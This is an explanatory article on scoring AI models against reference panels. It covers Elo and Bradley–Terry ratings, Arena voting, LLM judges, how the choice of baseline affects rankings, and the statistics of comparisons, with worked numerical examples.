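# Choosing reference panels of models for relative evaluation

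## What it means to score a model against other models

Relative evaluation scores an AI model by comparing it with other models. It includes win rates and ratings on public leaderboards, grades that one model gives another, and tests whose difficulty analysts estimate from earlier models' results. The more familiar alternative is to score a model against known correct answers. For example, a model that solves 430 of 500 arithmetic problems scores 86%, regardless of how other models perform.

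A relative score depends on the other models used to produce it. The model being evaluated is the candidate, and the models it is compared with or scored by are the reference panel. If a chatbot wins 70% of its comparisons with three other models, replacing them with stronger ones lowers that figure even though the chatbot has not changed. Readers therefore need to know which models were on the panel to interpret the score.

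Evaluators put up with this because answer keys run out. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, point out that for many complex tasks a definitive correct answer is hard to establish and sometimes doesn't exist, that closed questions miss the open-ended way people use chatbots, and that fixed test questions leak into training data over time. They sort benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether the scoring rests on an answer key or on human preference. (The line between answer keys and preferences isn't quite the line between absolute and relative scores. A test with an answer key becomes relative once the weight of each question depends on how other models did on it, and a preference test needs no other model at all if the comparison is with a person's work.)

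### Opponent, judge, member of a population

A panel model can contribute to a candidate's score by serving as its opponent. For example, a user asks for a wedding toast, the candidate and a panel model each write one, and the user picks the better toast. Some evaluations use the same opponent for every candidate, called the baseline.

A panel model can also judge the candidates instead of competing with them. For example, it might read two summaries of the same court ruling and choose the better one, or read one summary and grade it. Chiang and colleagues cite two well-known benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, that used OpenAI's GPT-4 this way as a cheap substitute for human raters. The judge's biases then affect the scores. If it favours long answers, candidates that write at length score higher.

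The panel's remaining role is to provide the population on which question difficulty is estimated. Suppose fifty models answer a 200-question exam with an answer key. Forty-eight of them solve question 12 and three solve question 90, so the analyst treats question 90 as harder and gives a new candidate more credit for solving it. Item response models do this formally, predicting success from a candidate's ability and a question's difficulty. The panel affects the candidate's score even though nobody compares two models' answers. If the fifty models had been stronger, more of them would have solved question 90 and it would have looked easier.

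### From votes to ratings

The best-known panel of opponents is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before voting for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote, and votes cast with the names visible don't count towards the ranking. After the vote, the site draws a new pair.

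Chiang and colleagues drew pairs of similarly strong models more often, whose order takes more votes to settle. They then weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair, so that frequent pairings would not dominate the result. They also filtered out conversations in which a model's or a company's name came up. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on some 50 models. LMArena, as the company later called itself, has since published its ranking code, which also reweights the data to treat models with few votes fairly.

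The simplest summary of such votes is the win rate, the share of a model's comparisons that it wins, with a tie usually counted as half a win. It is easy to read, but it depends on which opponents the model was compared with. Rating systems are designed to correct for this.

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, updates ratings after every game. It first predicts the result from the two current ratings:

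P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A's rating then changes by K × (result − prediction), where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The operator picks the constant K, and a large K gives recent games more weight. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that this update is a form of online gradient descent, in which each game moves the ratings a small step towards values that would have predicted it better.

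As a result, the order of games affects the final ratings. Suppose two models, A and B, start at 1000 with K = 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. A's expected chance of winning the second game is then 54.6%, so when B wins it, A loses 17.5 points and finishes at 998.5, with B at 1001.5. If B wins first instead, A finishes ahead. The extra weight on the latest game makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time.

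The Bradley–Terry model instead gives each competitor one unchanging strength. Write a and b for the strengths of A and B. Then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

and the analyst looks for the strengths that make the whole record of votes most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate). Multiplying a strength by 400 / ln 10, about 173.7, converts it to rating points, the units of the Elo scale. The formula then becomes identical to Elo's prediction, so the two systems share a curve and differ in how they find the ratings. A gap of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or 91%.

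According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023, the site switched from online Elo to Bradley–Terry because most language models, unlike chess players, don't change between games. The operators also had the full history of votes, so they could fit all the ratings to it at once. The new ratings were much more stable, and their confidence intervals reflected the uncertainty better than the old ones, which had been too wide.

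Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain of opponents. In a table of results from Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its votes against an older GPT-4 version, which is odds of about 2.1 to 1. That older version won 80% against a small model, Mistral 7B Instruct, or 4 to 1. The product is 8.5 to 1, so GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten the small model 89% of the time, and it won 90%. But when Tang and colleagues ran a statistical test of the Bradley–Terry assumption on Arena votes covering 129 models, they rejected it.

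### Three models, worked through

Suppose three hypothetical models, A, B and C, are compared in pairs, 100 times per pair, with no ties. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C 80 times.

At the maximum-likelihood solution, the number of wins that the fitted strengths predict for each model equals the number it actually had. A has 150 wins from 200 comparisons, B has 100 and C has 50. The record is symmetrical, so B must sit exactly midway between the others. Call the odds of A over B x. The odds of B over C are then also x, and those of A over C are x². For A the condition is

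100 · x / (1 + x) + 100 · x² / (1 + x²) = 150

which simplifies to x³ − x² − x − 3 = 0, with the solution x ≈ 2.13. In rating points that is 400 × log₁₀ 2.13, or about 131. A therefore stands 131 points above B, and B 131 above C.

| Pair | Actual wins out of 100 | Wins the fitted ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70 | 68.1 |
| B over C | 70 | 68.1 |
| A over C | 80 | 81.9 |

A's 70 wins in 100 against B imply a gap of 147 points, and so do B's 70 wins in 100 against C. Together, these gaps would put A 294 points above C. But A's 80 wins in 100 against C imply a gap of only 241 points. No single scale can match both figures, so the fitted gap between A and C is a compromise of 263 points.

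Votes determine only the gaps between ratings, however many are collected. Adding 500 points to all three models leaves every difference, and so every predicted win rate, unchanged, which means someone has to choose the zero point. With C at 1000, the ratings are 1263, 1131 and 1000. With the average at 1000, they are 1131, 1000 and 869, and the two lists contain the same information. Published conventions vary. Chiang and colleagues set the first model's strength to zero in their formulas. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, mention making all the strengths sum to zero. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, place the human professional at 1,000. To interpret a rating of 1500, a reader needs to know which convention produced it and who else was on the panel.

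### Are the leading models pulling apart?

Capabilities diverge when the gaps between models grow. Whether that is happening now depends heavily on how one measures a gap.

Votes on Arena's text ranking suggest that the top models are closely matched. Hays and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the top model won 58% of the time against the model in 20th place, which corresponds to about 56 rating points. Two years earlier, GPT-4 Turbo had led the previous GPT-4 by more than that. The gap between first and 20th place has since narrowed slightly. In the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, as reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, while the models in 18th and 22nd place had 1490 and 1488. The leader's expected win rate against the 20th-place model was therefore between 55% and 56%.

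Change the task and the picture loosens. In the same week, on Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stood first with 1824 points and the 20th-placed model had 1674. That gap of 150 points means a win rate of about 70%. (It would be a mistake to compare the 1824 with the 1527, since each ranking has its own panel and its own zero. The gaps within each ranking do convert into win rates, and those one can set side by side.)

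The Remote Labor Index scores AI agents against human professionals. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 real freelance projects, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analyses, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues call it an absolute measure because it doesn't depend on other models, but it is still a comparison with a fixed human baseline.

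The leading models are far apart by this measure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 an automation rate of 41.3%, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which means Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects as either. Yet Arena's voters were split almost evenly between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 that same month, at somewhat different effort settings. Opus 5.5 had 1506 points on the text ranking and Fable 5.2 had 1503, which is a tie. Fable 5.2 led by five points on web pages, also within the margin of error.

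These results are compatible. An Arena voter judges replies to their own question, and if both models answer it well, the vote depends on taste, which pulls win rates towards 50%. A freelance project gives a weaker model many more chances to fail, and one corrupt file can make the whole delivery unacceptable. This probably explains most of the difference between the results, though neither source tests it directly.

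The Remote Labor Index measures gaps between agents in more than one way. When it launched in October 2025, the best of its six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 0.8%. On 240 projects, that is roughly six successes against two, too few to rank the agents with confidence. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare the agents' deliverables with each other and judge which came closer to satisfying the brief. On the resulting scale, Manus scored 509 and Gemini 411, a gap equivalent to a 64% win rate for Manus. Both scored far below the human professional's 1,000.

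How much the gap changed during 2026 depends on how it is measured. *AI打工大排行* (2026), 新智元's Chinese report on an update to the index, gives July scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8. November's scores were 41.3% and 21%. The difference grew from 7.8 percentage points to about 20, but the ratio barely moved, from 1.9 to 2.0. If one treats the automation rate as the chance of beating the human baseline and converts it with the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap grew from about 130 rating points to about 170. Someone could therefore use the same four numbers to report rapid divergence, no divergence or moderate divergence. The July gap should also be read with some caution because Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and the other models $50.

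A strict enough pass mark can also hide differences between models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI and judged them by the standard Epoch expects of an employee. None of the six met it, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

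## How much a comparison tells when one model is much stronger

A baseline model is saturated when nearly every comparison with it has the same outcome. This can hide the differences between the other models, whether the baseline is much stronger or much weaker than they are. For example, if a grandmaster beats everyone in a school chess club, or a beginner loses to everyone, the results don't show who the club's best player is.

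### The information in one comparison

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the cost of a distant opponent has an exact measure. If p is the candidate's chance of winning, the information in one comparison is

p(1 − p)

If one model beats the other with probability p, the Fisher information from one comparison about the gap between their strengths is p(1 − p). The inverse of the Fisher information gives the variance of a good estimate, so after n independent comparisons, the variance of the estimated gap is about 1 / (n · p(1 − p)).

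The formula combines two effects. The variance of an observed win rate is p(1 − p) / n, so lopsided match-ups are less noisy. But the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is also p(1 − p), so the win rate in a lopsided match-up barely moves when the candidate improves. The variance of the strength estimate is the variance of the win rate divided by the square of that slope, or 1 / (n p(1 − p)), which grows as the match-up becomes more lopsided.

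The information from one comparison is 0.25 when the two models are equally strong, 0.083 when they are 400 rating points apart, and 0.0098 when they are 800 points apart. One comparison between equal models therefore gives as much information as about three at a gap of 400 points, or about 25 at 800. A baseline 400 points stronger than the model being evaluated gives as little information as one 400 points weaker.

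Suppose two candidates are 35 points apart, so the better one would win 55% of direct comparisons. Each is compared with the same baseline 500 times, with no ties.

| Baseline's position | Expected wins out of 500 | Expected difference, in standard errors | Comparisons per candidate for a difference of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the candidates' level | 263 and 237 | 1.6 | 790 |
| 400 points below | 459 and 450 | 0.9 | 2,400 |
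| 800 points below | 495.5 and 494.5 | 0.3 | 20,000 |

With a baseline 800 points below the candidates, the better candidate would be expected to win only one more comparison in 500 than the other. It would finish ahead about 62% of the time, compared with 94% if the baseline were at the candidates' level.

Even the well-placed baseline is less efficient than comparing the two candidates directly. A direct comparison on 500 prompts would take half as many judgments, and its expected result would be 2.2 standard errors from an even split. A baseline saves work only when there are many candidates, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

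All these figures assume that the comparisons are independent, which is rarely true. Two candidates usually answer the same prompts, and both benefit where the baseline wrote a poor answer. Taking the difference between their results on each prompt (a paired analysis) cancels this shared luck. If the two candidates' results had a correlation of 0.3, the 1.6 standard errors in the table would become 1.9. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which scores models on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark, notes that comparing two of them would need a paired analysis, but lacks one and so treats the runs as independent. Ignoring dependence can also overstate the evidence. When a judge reads the same two answers in both orders, its two verdicts provide less information than verdicts on two separate prompts.

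Judges also add noise, mostly in close contests. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline o3-mini on 500 prompts, three times with identical settings. The overall scores were similar (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5), but between any two runs the outcome changed on about 21% of prompts. It changed on 43% of the prompts that the judge had first called a tie, and on only about 5% of those with the widest margins. The most informative comparisons are therefore also the least repeatable individually, and an evaluator needs enough of them for the noise to average out. Five hundred prompts were not enough to fix a rank. GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models in the three runs, because several neighbours scored within about two points of each other.

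### Twenty-two baselines on one benchmark

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how a badly placed baseline, or "anchor", affects a real ranking. They used 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, of which 500 are hard technical requests and 250 are creative writing. Five open-weight models each judged all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, which made 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 in all.

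From the full record, they could reconstruct the ranking that each of the 22 models would have produced as the only baseline. They compared each of these rankings with the Bradley–Terry ranking from all pairs under the same judge, and separately with Arena's ranking by human voters as of September 2025. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

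Agreement with the all-pairs ranking is highest when the baseline is a mid-ranked model and falls when the baseline is stronger or weaker. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, the correlation with the all-pairs ranking was 0.957, and 5 of the 231 model pairs were ordered differently. With the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, as the baseline, the correlation was 0.818, and 21 pairs were ordered differently.

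The curve is better established at its strong end, where o3 was the worst baseline under all five judges. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model compared with the others, was second worst under DeepSeek-V3 but better than average under both of OpenAI's GPT-OSS judges. Those judges rank the models somewhat differently, so Maverick may not have been near the bottom in their rankings. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the analysis on AlpacaEval with 11 models, the effect at the weak end was clear. The old Falcon 40B reached only 0.600, against 0.964 for the best baselines.

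Saturation explains this. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If only wins, ties and losses count, every candidate gets the same result on those 500 prompts, so only the remaining 250 affect the ranking.

The team called a prompt informative for two candidates if they received different verdicts against the baseline. Averaged over all pairs, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest of the 22 baselines. The figure for o3 is higher than 250 prompts out of 750 would allow because the judges used five verdicts, which separate a narrow defeat from a clear one, a distinction that a plain win rate loses. Differences in informativeness across baselines accounted for about 59% of the variation in agreement with the all-pairs ranking.

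Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts it takes to tell two candidates apart with a one-sided sign test, which counts how often each candidate got the better verdict and ignores prompts where the verdicts were the same. They allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm and required an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Informative prompts on which the better candidate comes out ahead | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts, best baseline (61% informative) | Total prompts, o3 as baseline (45% informative) |
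|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard v2.0's 750 prompts are more than enough to detect a 60% edge but too few to detect a 55% edge, with any baseline. In a simulation where 54% of prompts were informative, Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each margin, reduced the number of prompts needed to detect the 55% edge from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than the benchmark has.

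AlpacaEval's documentation gives a much more optimistic estimate, that 150 prompts are enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models. The two results are consistent because the models in that analysis varied widely in quality, with win rates from about 15% to 95%, and almost any test can separate models that far apart. Developers choosing between two versions of the same model face a situation closer to the first row of the table.

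Don-Yehiya and colleagues also conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. Using all pairs, the five judges' agreement with human voters ranged from 0.333 to 0.514, a spread of 0.181. With the judge held fixed, changing the baseline moved agreement by between 0.181 and 0.305. These figures slightly overstate the baseline's relative effect, because the spread between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options, and there were 22 baselines but only five judges. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison, and they are about 0.07 across the judges and between 0.04 and 0.07 across the baselines, so the conclusion still holds.

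The study doesn't establish which middling baseline is best. Agreement with human voters was low, averaging 0.48 across the baselines under DeepSeek-V3, which means about 74% of pairs were in the same order. The all-pairs ranking did hardly better, at 0.495, so most of the disagreement with people comes from something other than the baseline, such as the judge's taste or the fact that Arena's voters ask their own questions. The best baseline also differs between the two rankings used for comparison. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the all-pairs ranking, but Qwen3 32B came closest to the human one. Qwen3 235B was second best against the human ranking and third worst against the all-pairs ranking, while o3 was last against both.

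(The paper's tables don't quite match. The correlations quoted here for individual baselines come from the tables that list all 22 for each judge. The summary that compares the judges gives DeepSeek-V3 a best and worst of 0.983 and 0.844 against all pairs, where the full list has 0.957 and 0.818. The range of 0.181 to 0.305 comes from that summary, and the full lists would make it roughly 0.16 to 0.30.)

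An evaluator seldom knows in advance which models will be middling, but a small pilot can rule out the bad choices. The team drew ten prompts and a few models at random, used them to estimate each potential baseline's informativeness, and repeated the draw 30 times. The estimates' correlation with the full results was above 0.86 with three or more models and above 0.91 with eight or more. The strongest and weakest models were always among the three least informative baselines. But most of the 22 potential baselines have an informativeness between 53% and 61%, and ten prompts are too few to determine much about their order within that range.

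They also advise using a study's natural reference point as the baseline if it has one, such as the existing method that a new one is meant to improve on. With up to three models, they suggest comparing every pair, since this takes no more comparisons than testing each model against an outside baseline. A baseline of middling strength in one group may be weak in another, so an evaluation of the strongest models needs a stronger baseline.

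### Replacing baselines in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Benchmarks with a fixed baseline saturate as models improve. AlpacaEval started in 2023 with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as its baseline. On the early leaderboard, GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time, Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, Claude and ChatGPT were 36 Elo points apart and more than 300 above the baseline, which is close to the worked example above. Their win rates differed by 1.4 standard errors, based on the published standard errors and assuming the runs were independent. With a baseline at their own level, the difference would have been about 2.1 standard errors on the same 805 prompts.

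On 3 January 2024, AlpacaEval's developers changed the baseline to GPT-4 Turbo to make the benchmark harder and bring it closer to the state of the art. They changed the judge at the same time, so scores from before and after are not comparable. The new baseline also seems to rank existing models less accurately than some alternatives. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the GPT-4 Turbo preview, apparently the same model, as a baseline on AlpacaEval, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.782 with the all-pairs ranking. It put six of 55 pairs in the wrong order, compared with one when Mixtral 8x22B was the baseline. A baseline chosen from the strongest models leaves room to measure the next generation, but it separates existing models poorly until that generation arrives.

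Arena-Hard began the same way. In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as what they called a strong baseline. GPT-4 Turbo compared each candidate's answers with the baseline's on 500 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. They then fitted Bradley–Terry strengths and converted them into win rates against the baseline. Only three of the other 35 models scored above 50%, and scores ranged from 3.0% to 82.6%.

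Win rates at the ends of such a scale look more precise than they are. The smallest model on that leaderboard, Gemma 2B, had a confidence interval 1.3 percentage points wide, while Claude 3 Sonnet, near the baseline at 46.8%, had one 4.3 points wide. When both are converted into rating points, Gemma's interval is the wider one, at about 77 points compared with about 30 for Claude. The loss of precision is visible when results are reported directly as ratings. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for passages written by language models and for the human originals. The human text was rated far above the models, and its interval was 108 points wide, compared with 64 for a model rated closer to the others.

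The field soon passed GPT-4's first version. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a record of 72 models on the same 500 prompts, has 29 of them above the midpoint, with o1-mini highest at 0.79. (This is an average of graded verdicts, so it isn't directly comparable with the win rates at launch.)

Version 2.0 uses o3-mini as the baseline for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. o3-mini was a good choice for the models of early 2025, since it was the most informative of the 22 baselines that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that o3, released in April 2025, wins 86.8% of comparisons on the hard prompts and 92.4% on creative writing. At those win rates, a comparison carries 46% and 28%, respectively, of the information that an even match would. Comparisons with stronger models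 released since then presumably carry even less.

The same baseline is too strong for small models. *RSI Arena* (2026) lists Arena-Hard v2 scores for twelve of them, ranging from 0.6 to 12.0. Eight score between 3.3 and 5.9, including three at exactly 4.9. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with an answer key, the same eight range from 2.3% to 48.3%. The two tests measure different things, so the models may differ less in chat than in science, but comparisons with a baseline that wins 95% of the time would hardly reveal large differences in chat even if they existed.

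Studies can run the same benchmark with different baselines. *SPARD* (2026) reports results on Arena-Hard v2.0 creative writing with o1 as the baseline and GPT-4o as the judge, so its win rates shouldn't be compared directly with those measured against Gemini 2.0 Flash. AlpacaEval offers a partial remedy. It fits a regression to correct for the judge's preference for long answers, and the fitted model can also predict a model's win rate against baselines it was never compared with, though the accuracy of these predictions depends on the regression. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* warns that AlpacaEval's raw and length-corrected scores both depend on the reference answers, and that the benchmark's well-known correlation of 0.98 with Arena applies only to the default judge and baseline.

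### Measuring a wide gap in steps

An evaluator sometimes wants to measure a large gap, such as the one between this year's best model and a model from three years ago. The spacing of the reference models that suits this task differs from the spacing that suits telling two similar candidates apart.

Direct comparison works badly when two models are 800 Elo points apart. The weaker model wins only about once in 101 comparisons, and the estimate of the gap depends on counting those wins. In 100 comparisons, there is a 37% chance that the weaker model never wins, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap infinite. The alternative is to measure the gap between the weak model and an intermediate one, then the gap between the intermediate model and the strong one, and add the two.

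More links mean more information per comparison but fewer comparisons per link, and the errors of all the links add up. Let D be the total gap in logits, the natural units of Bradley–Terry strength (one logit is 173.7 rating points). Split it into k equal links of size d = D / k, and share N comparisons equally between them. Each link then has a variance of k / (N · p(1 − p)), where p is the stronger model's chance of winning across one link. The sum over k links is

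variance = k² / (N · p(1 − p)) = D² / (N · d² · p(1 − p))

Since D and N are fixed, the best link length d is the one that maximizes d² · p(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives (d / 2) · tanh(d / 2) = 1, so d ≈ 2.4 logits. This equals 417 rating points, or a 92% win rate for the stronger model.

The ideal length for a link is therefore a distance that nearly halves an evaluator's power to separate two close candidates. In the first task, the baseline's distance only reduces that power. Here, each link has to span part of the total distance, and a short link spans little of it while adding its own error.

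For an 800-point gap, the best design uses a single model midway between the two, which reduces the variance from 102 / N to 48 / N. The table gives the standard error for 1,000 total comparisons. The last column gives the gap an evaluator would find on average if the judge reversed 2% of its verdicts at random.

| Intermediate models | Length of each link | Win rate on each link | Standard error of the total gap | Gap found with 2% of verdicts reversed |
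|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 99% | 55 | 607 |
| 1 | 400 | 91% | 38 | 736 |
| 2 | 267 | 82% | 43 | 755 |
| 3 | 200 | 76% | 51 | 761 |
| 4 | 160 | 72% | 61 | 764 |

The last column shows why to prefer shorter links than the formula recommends. On a long link the estimate depends on rare upsets, which often have little to do with ability. The judge may make a mistake, or the stronger model may refuse a harmless request or cut its answer off halfway. Reversing two verdicts in a hundred hardly matters if the weaker model wins 24 times in a hundred anyway, but if it should win only once, its wins triple and a gap of 800 points looks like 607. More comparisons don't reduce this error, because it is a bias rather than a sampling error. If we combine the bias and the standard error as the root of the sum of their squares, two intermediate models now give a smaller total error than one, about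 62 points against 74.

The shape of the assumed curve also matters more when the two models are far apart in strength. Suppose the chance of winning followed a cumulative normal curve with the same slope in the middle as the Bradley–Terry curve. A 76% win rate would then imply a gap of 196 points instead of 200, a negligible difference, but a 99% win rate would imply a gap of about 645 points instead of 800.

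Some prompts also separate two models more than others. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al.) reports that GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but on 53% of those asking for film recommendations, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 30 prompts per topic. In an extreme case, two models are 800 points apart on half of all prompts and equal on the rest. The stronger one wins 74.5% overall, which converts to a gap of 186 points. If the two are instead linked by a chain of four comparisons through intermediate models, each with a gap of 200 points on the first half of the prompts and zero on the second, the measured gaps add up to 369 points, much closer to the average gap of 400. But the chain then predicts that the stronger model would win 89% of direct comparisons, not the actual 74.5%. Someone who wants to know how often users would prefer the new model to the old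 one should compare the two directly.

A chain of comparisons through intermediate models is also valid only if the differences between neighboring models can be added together, and model judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The intermediate models must still be available, which is one reason to keep a fixed set of them at increasing levels of strength.

### Choosing the next pair

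A public leaderboard has to make these choices continuously, since every visitor's vote goes to some pair of models. LMSYS published the rule for Chatbot Arena in 2024. The site drew each pair with a probability proportional to the expected reduction in the width of that pair's confidence interval:

P(pair) ∝ √(Σ / n) − √(Σ / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and Σ is the estimated variance of its result. If one takes Σ to be simply p(1 − p), an even pair with 100 votes is about 1.7 times as likely to come up as a pair with the same number of votes and a 91% win rate. It is about eight times as likely to come up as another even pair that already has 400 votes. The rule therefore responds to closeness but much more strongly to neglect. (Swiss tournaments, which match entrants with similar records, rely on closeness more heavily.)

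LMSYS tested the rule in a simulation, with strengths fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate the table of pairwise win rates to a precision of 0.2, drawing pairs at random took 6,800 votes and the adaptive rule took 4,400. The saving was much smaller for the ratings, where a precision of 0.3 took 17,200 votes with random pairs and 16,400 with the rule. This is probably because the rule is designed to estimate each pair's win rate separately, while a rating pools evidence from all of a model's opponents, so a badly chosen pair wastes fewer votes. The simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the test leaves out the errors that make lopsided pairs misleading in practice.

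## Preferences that do not fit one scale

One rating per model is enough only if the comparisons fit on a single scale, which they can fail to do in three ways. They may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They may put the models in a consistent order, but with A beating C by more or less than the A–B and B–C results imply. Or the voters may belong to groups that want different things, so that the overall win rates don't match any group's preferences.

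Cycles among closely matched models are often due to chance. In the win rates that LMSYS published in 2024, Claude 2.1 won 52% of its votes against Mixtral 8x7B, Mixtral won 51% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 Turbo won 51% against Claude 2.1. These results form a cycle, but each pair had only 351 to 869 votes, so each margin is about one standard error or less. Three equally good models would produce a cycle a quarter of the time by chance, since two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles.

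Win rates can fail to fit a single Bradley–Terry scale even when there is no cycle, and this is harder to spot than a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, but the real figure could be 60% or 95%.

Disagreement between groups can cause both of the other failures. Suppose a third of users rank the models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Every user is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

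### An example with two winners

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. There is no cycle, and A beats both of the others.

A plausible set of users could produce these numbers. Suppose 50% rank the models A, B, C, 10% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A might be a chatbot with a blunt manner that 60% of people like and 40% dislike, while B and C share a gentler manner and B is the better of the two. Comparisons with A then mostly measure taste, while the comparison between B and C measures quality.

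When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the models by their total wins, because the fitted strengths reproduce each model's total. With one comparison per pair, the expected wins are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 for B, and 0.5 for C. B comes first, 25 rating points ahead of A, even though A beats B more often than not. If C is removed, A leads B by 70 points, although both models and the preferences between them are unchanged.

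The order also depends on how often each pair is compared. If A and B are compared 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit gives them equal ratings. If they are compared three times as often, A leads by 31 points.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted, all pairs equally common | Fitted, A–B three times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% | 54% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% | 73% |
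| A over C | 60% | 74% | 77% |

When the Bradley–Terry model is true, the choice of pairs affects only the precision of the estimates, and every schedule that connects the models being compared leads to the same strengths given enough votes. When the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, there are no true strengths to estimate. Fitting it gives the strengths that best predict the recorded comparisons on average, so the results depend on the mix of comparisons, and collecting more votes in the same mix doesn't remove that dependence.

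*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) treats a ranking from a misspecified fit as a projection of the comparisons that went into it, and warns against reading it as a true order of preference. It also describes a check in which the analyst fits Bradley–Terry to some of the comparisons and sees whether each pair's own win rate predicts the rest better than the fitted model does. With about 80 votes spread evenly over the three pairs, a standard likelihood-ratio test would detect a misfit as large as the one in the example four times out of five.

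But detecting the misfit doesn't settle which model should rank first. Most users (60%) rank A first, while B has the better average rank (1.7 against 1.8). Someone choosing a single chatbot for everyone might reasonably pick either.

### What Arena's reweighting corrects

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's published policy, says that new and leading models may appear in more battles than others. It adds that the regression behind the scores uses reweighting to keep them unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". This is a strong claim given what uneven schedules do in the example, but it is correct under certain premises.

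The 2024 paper by LMSYS defines the target of the scores as the Bradley–Terry strengths that would fit best if every pair of models in the pool were equally likely to be compared. The site's inverse weighting of votes recovers this target from uneven data. In the example, when A and B are compared three times as often as the other pairs, each vote between them counts one third as much, and B is again 25 points ahead. This works even though the Bradley–Terry model is false here, because the target is only the best fit. LMSYS computes the confidence intervals with the "sandwich" estimator, which also remains valid when the model is false.

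(Strictly speaking, only the estimated win rates of individual pairs are unbiased in the textbook sense. The strengths are a curved function of those win rates, so they approach the target as votes accumulate.)

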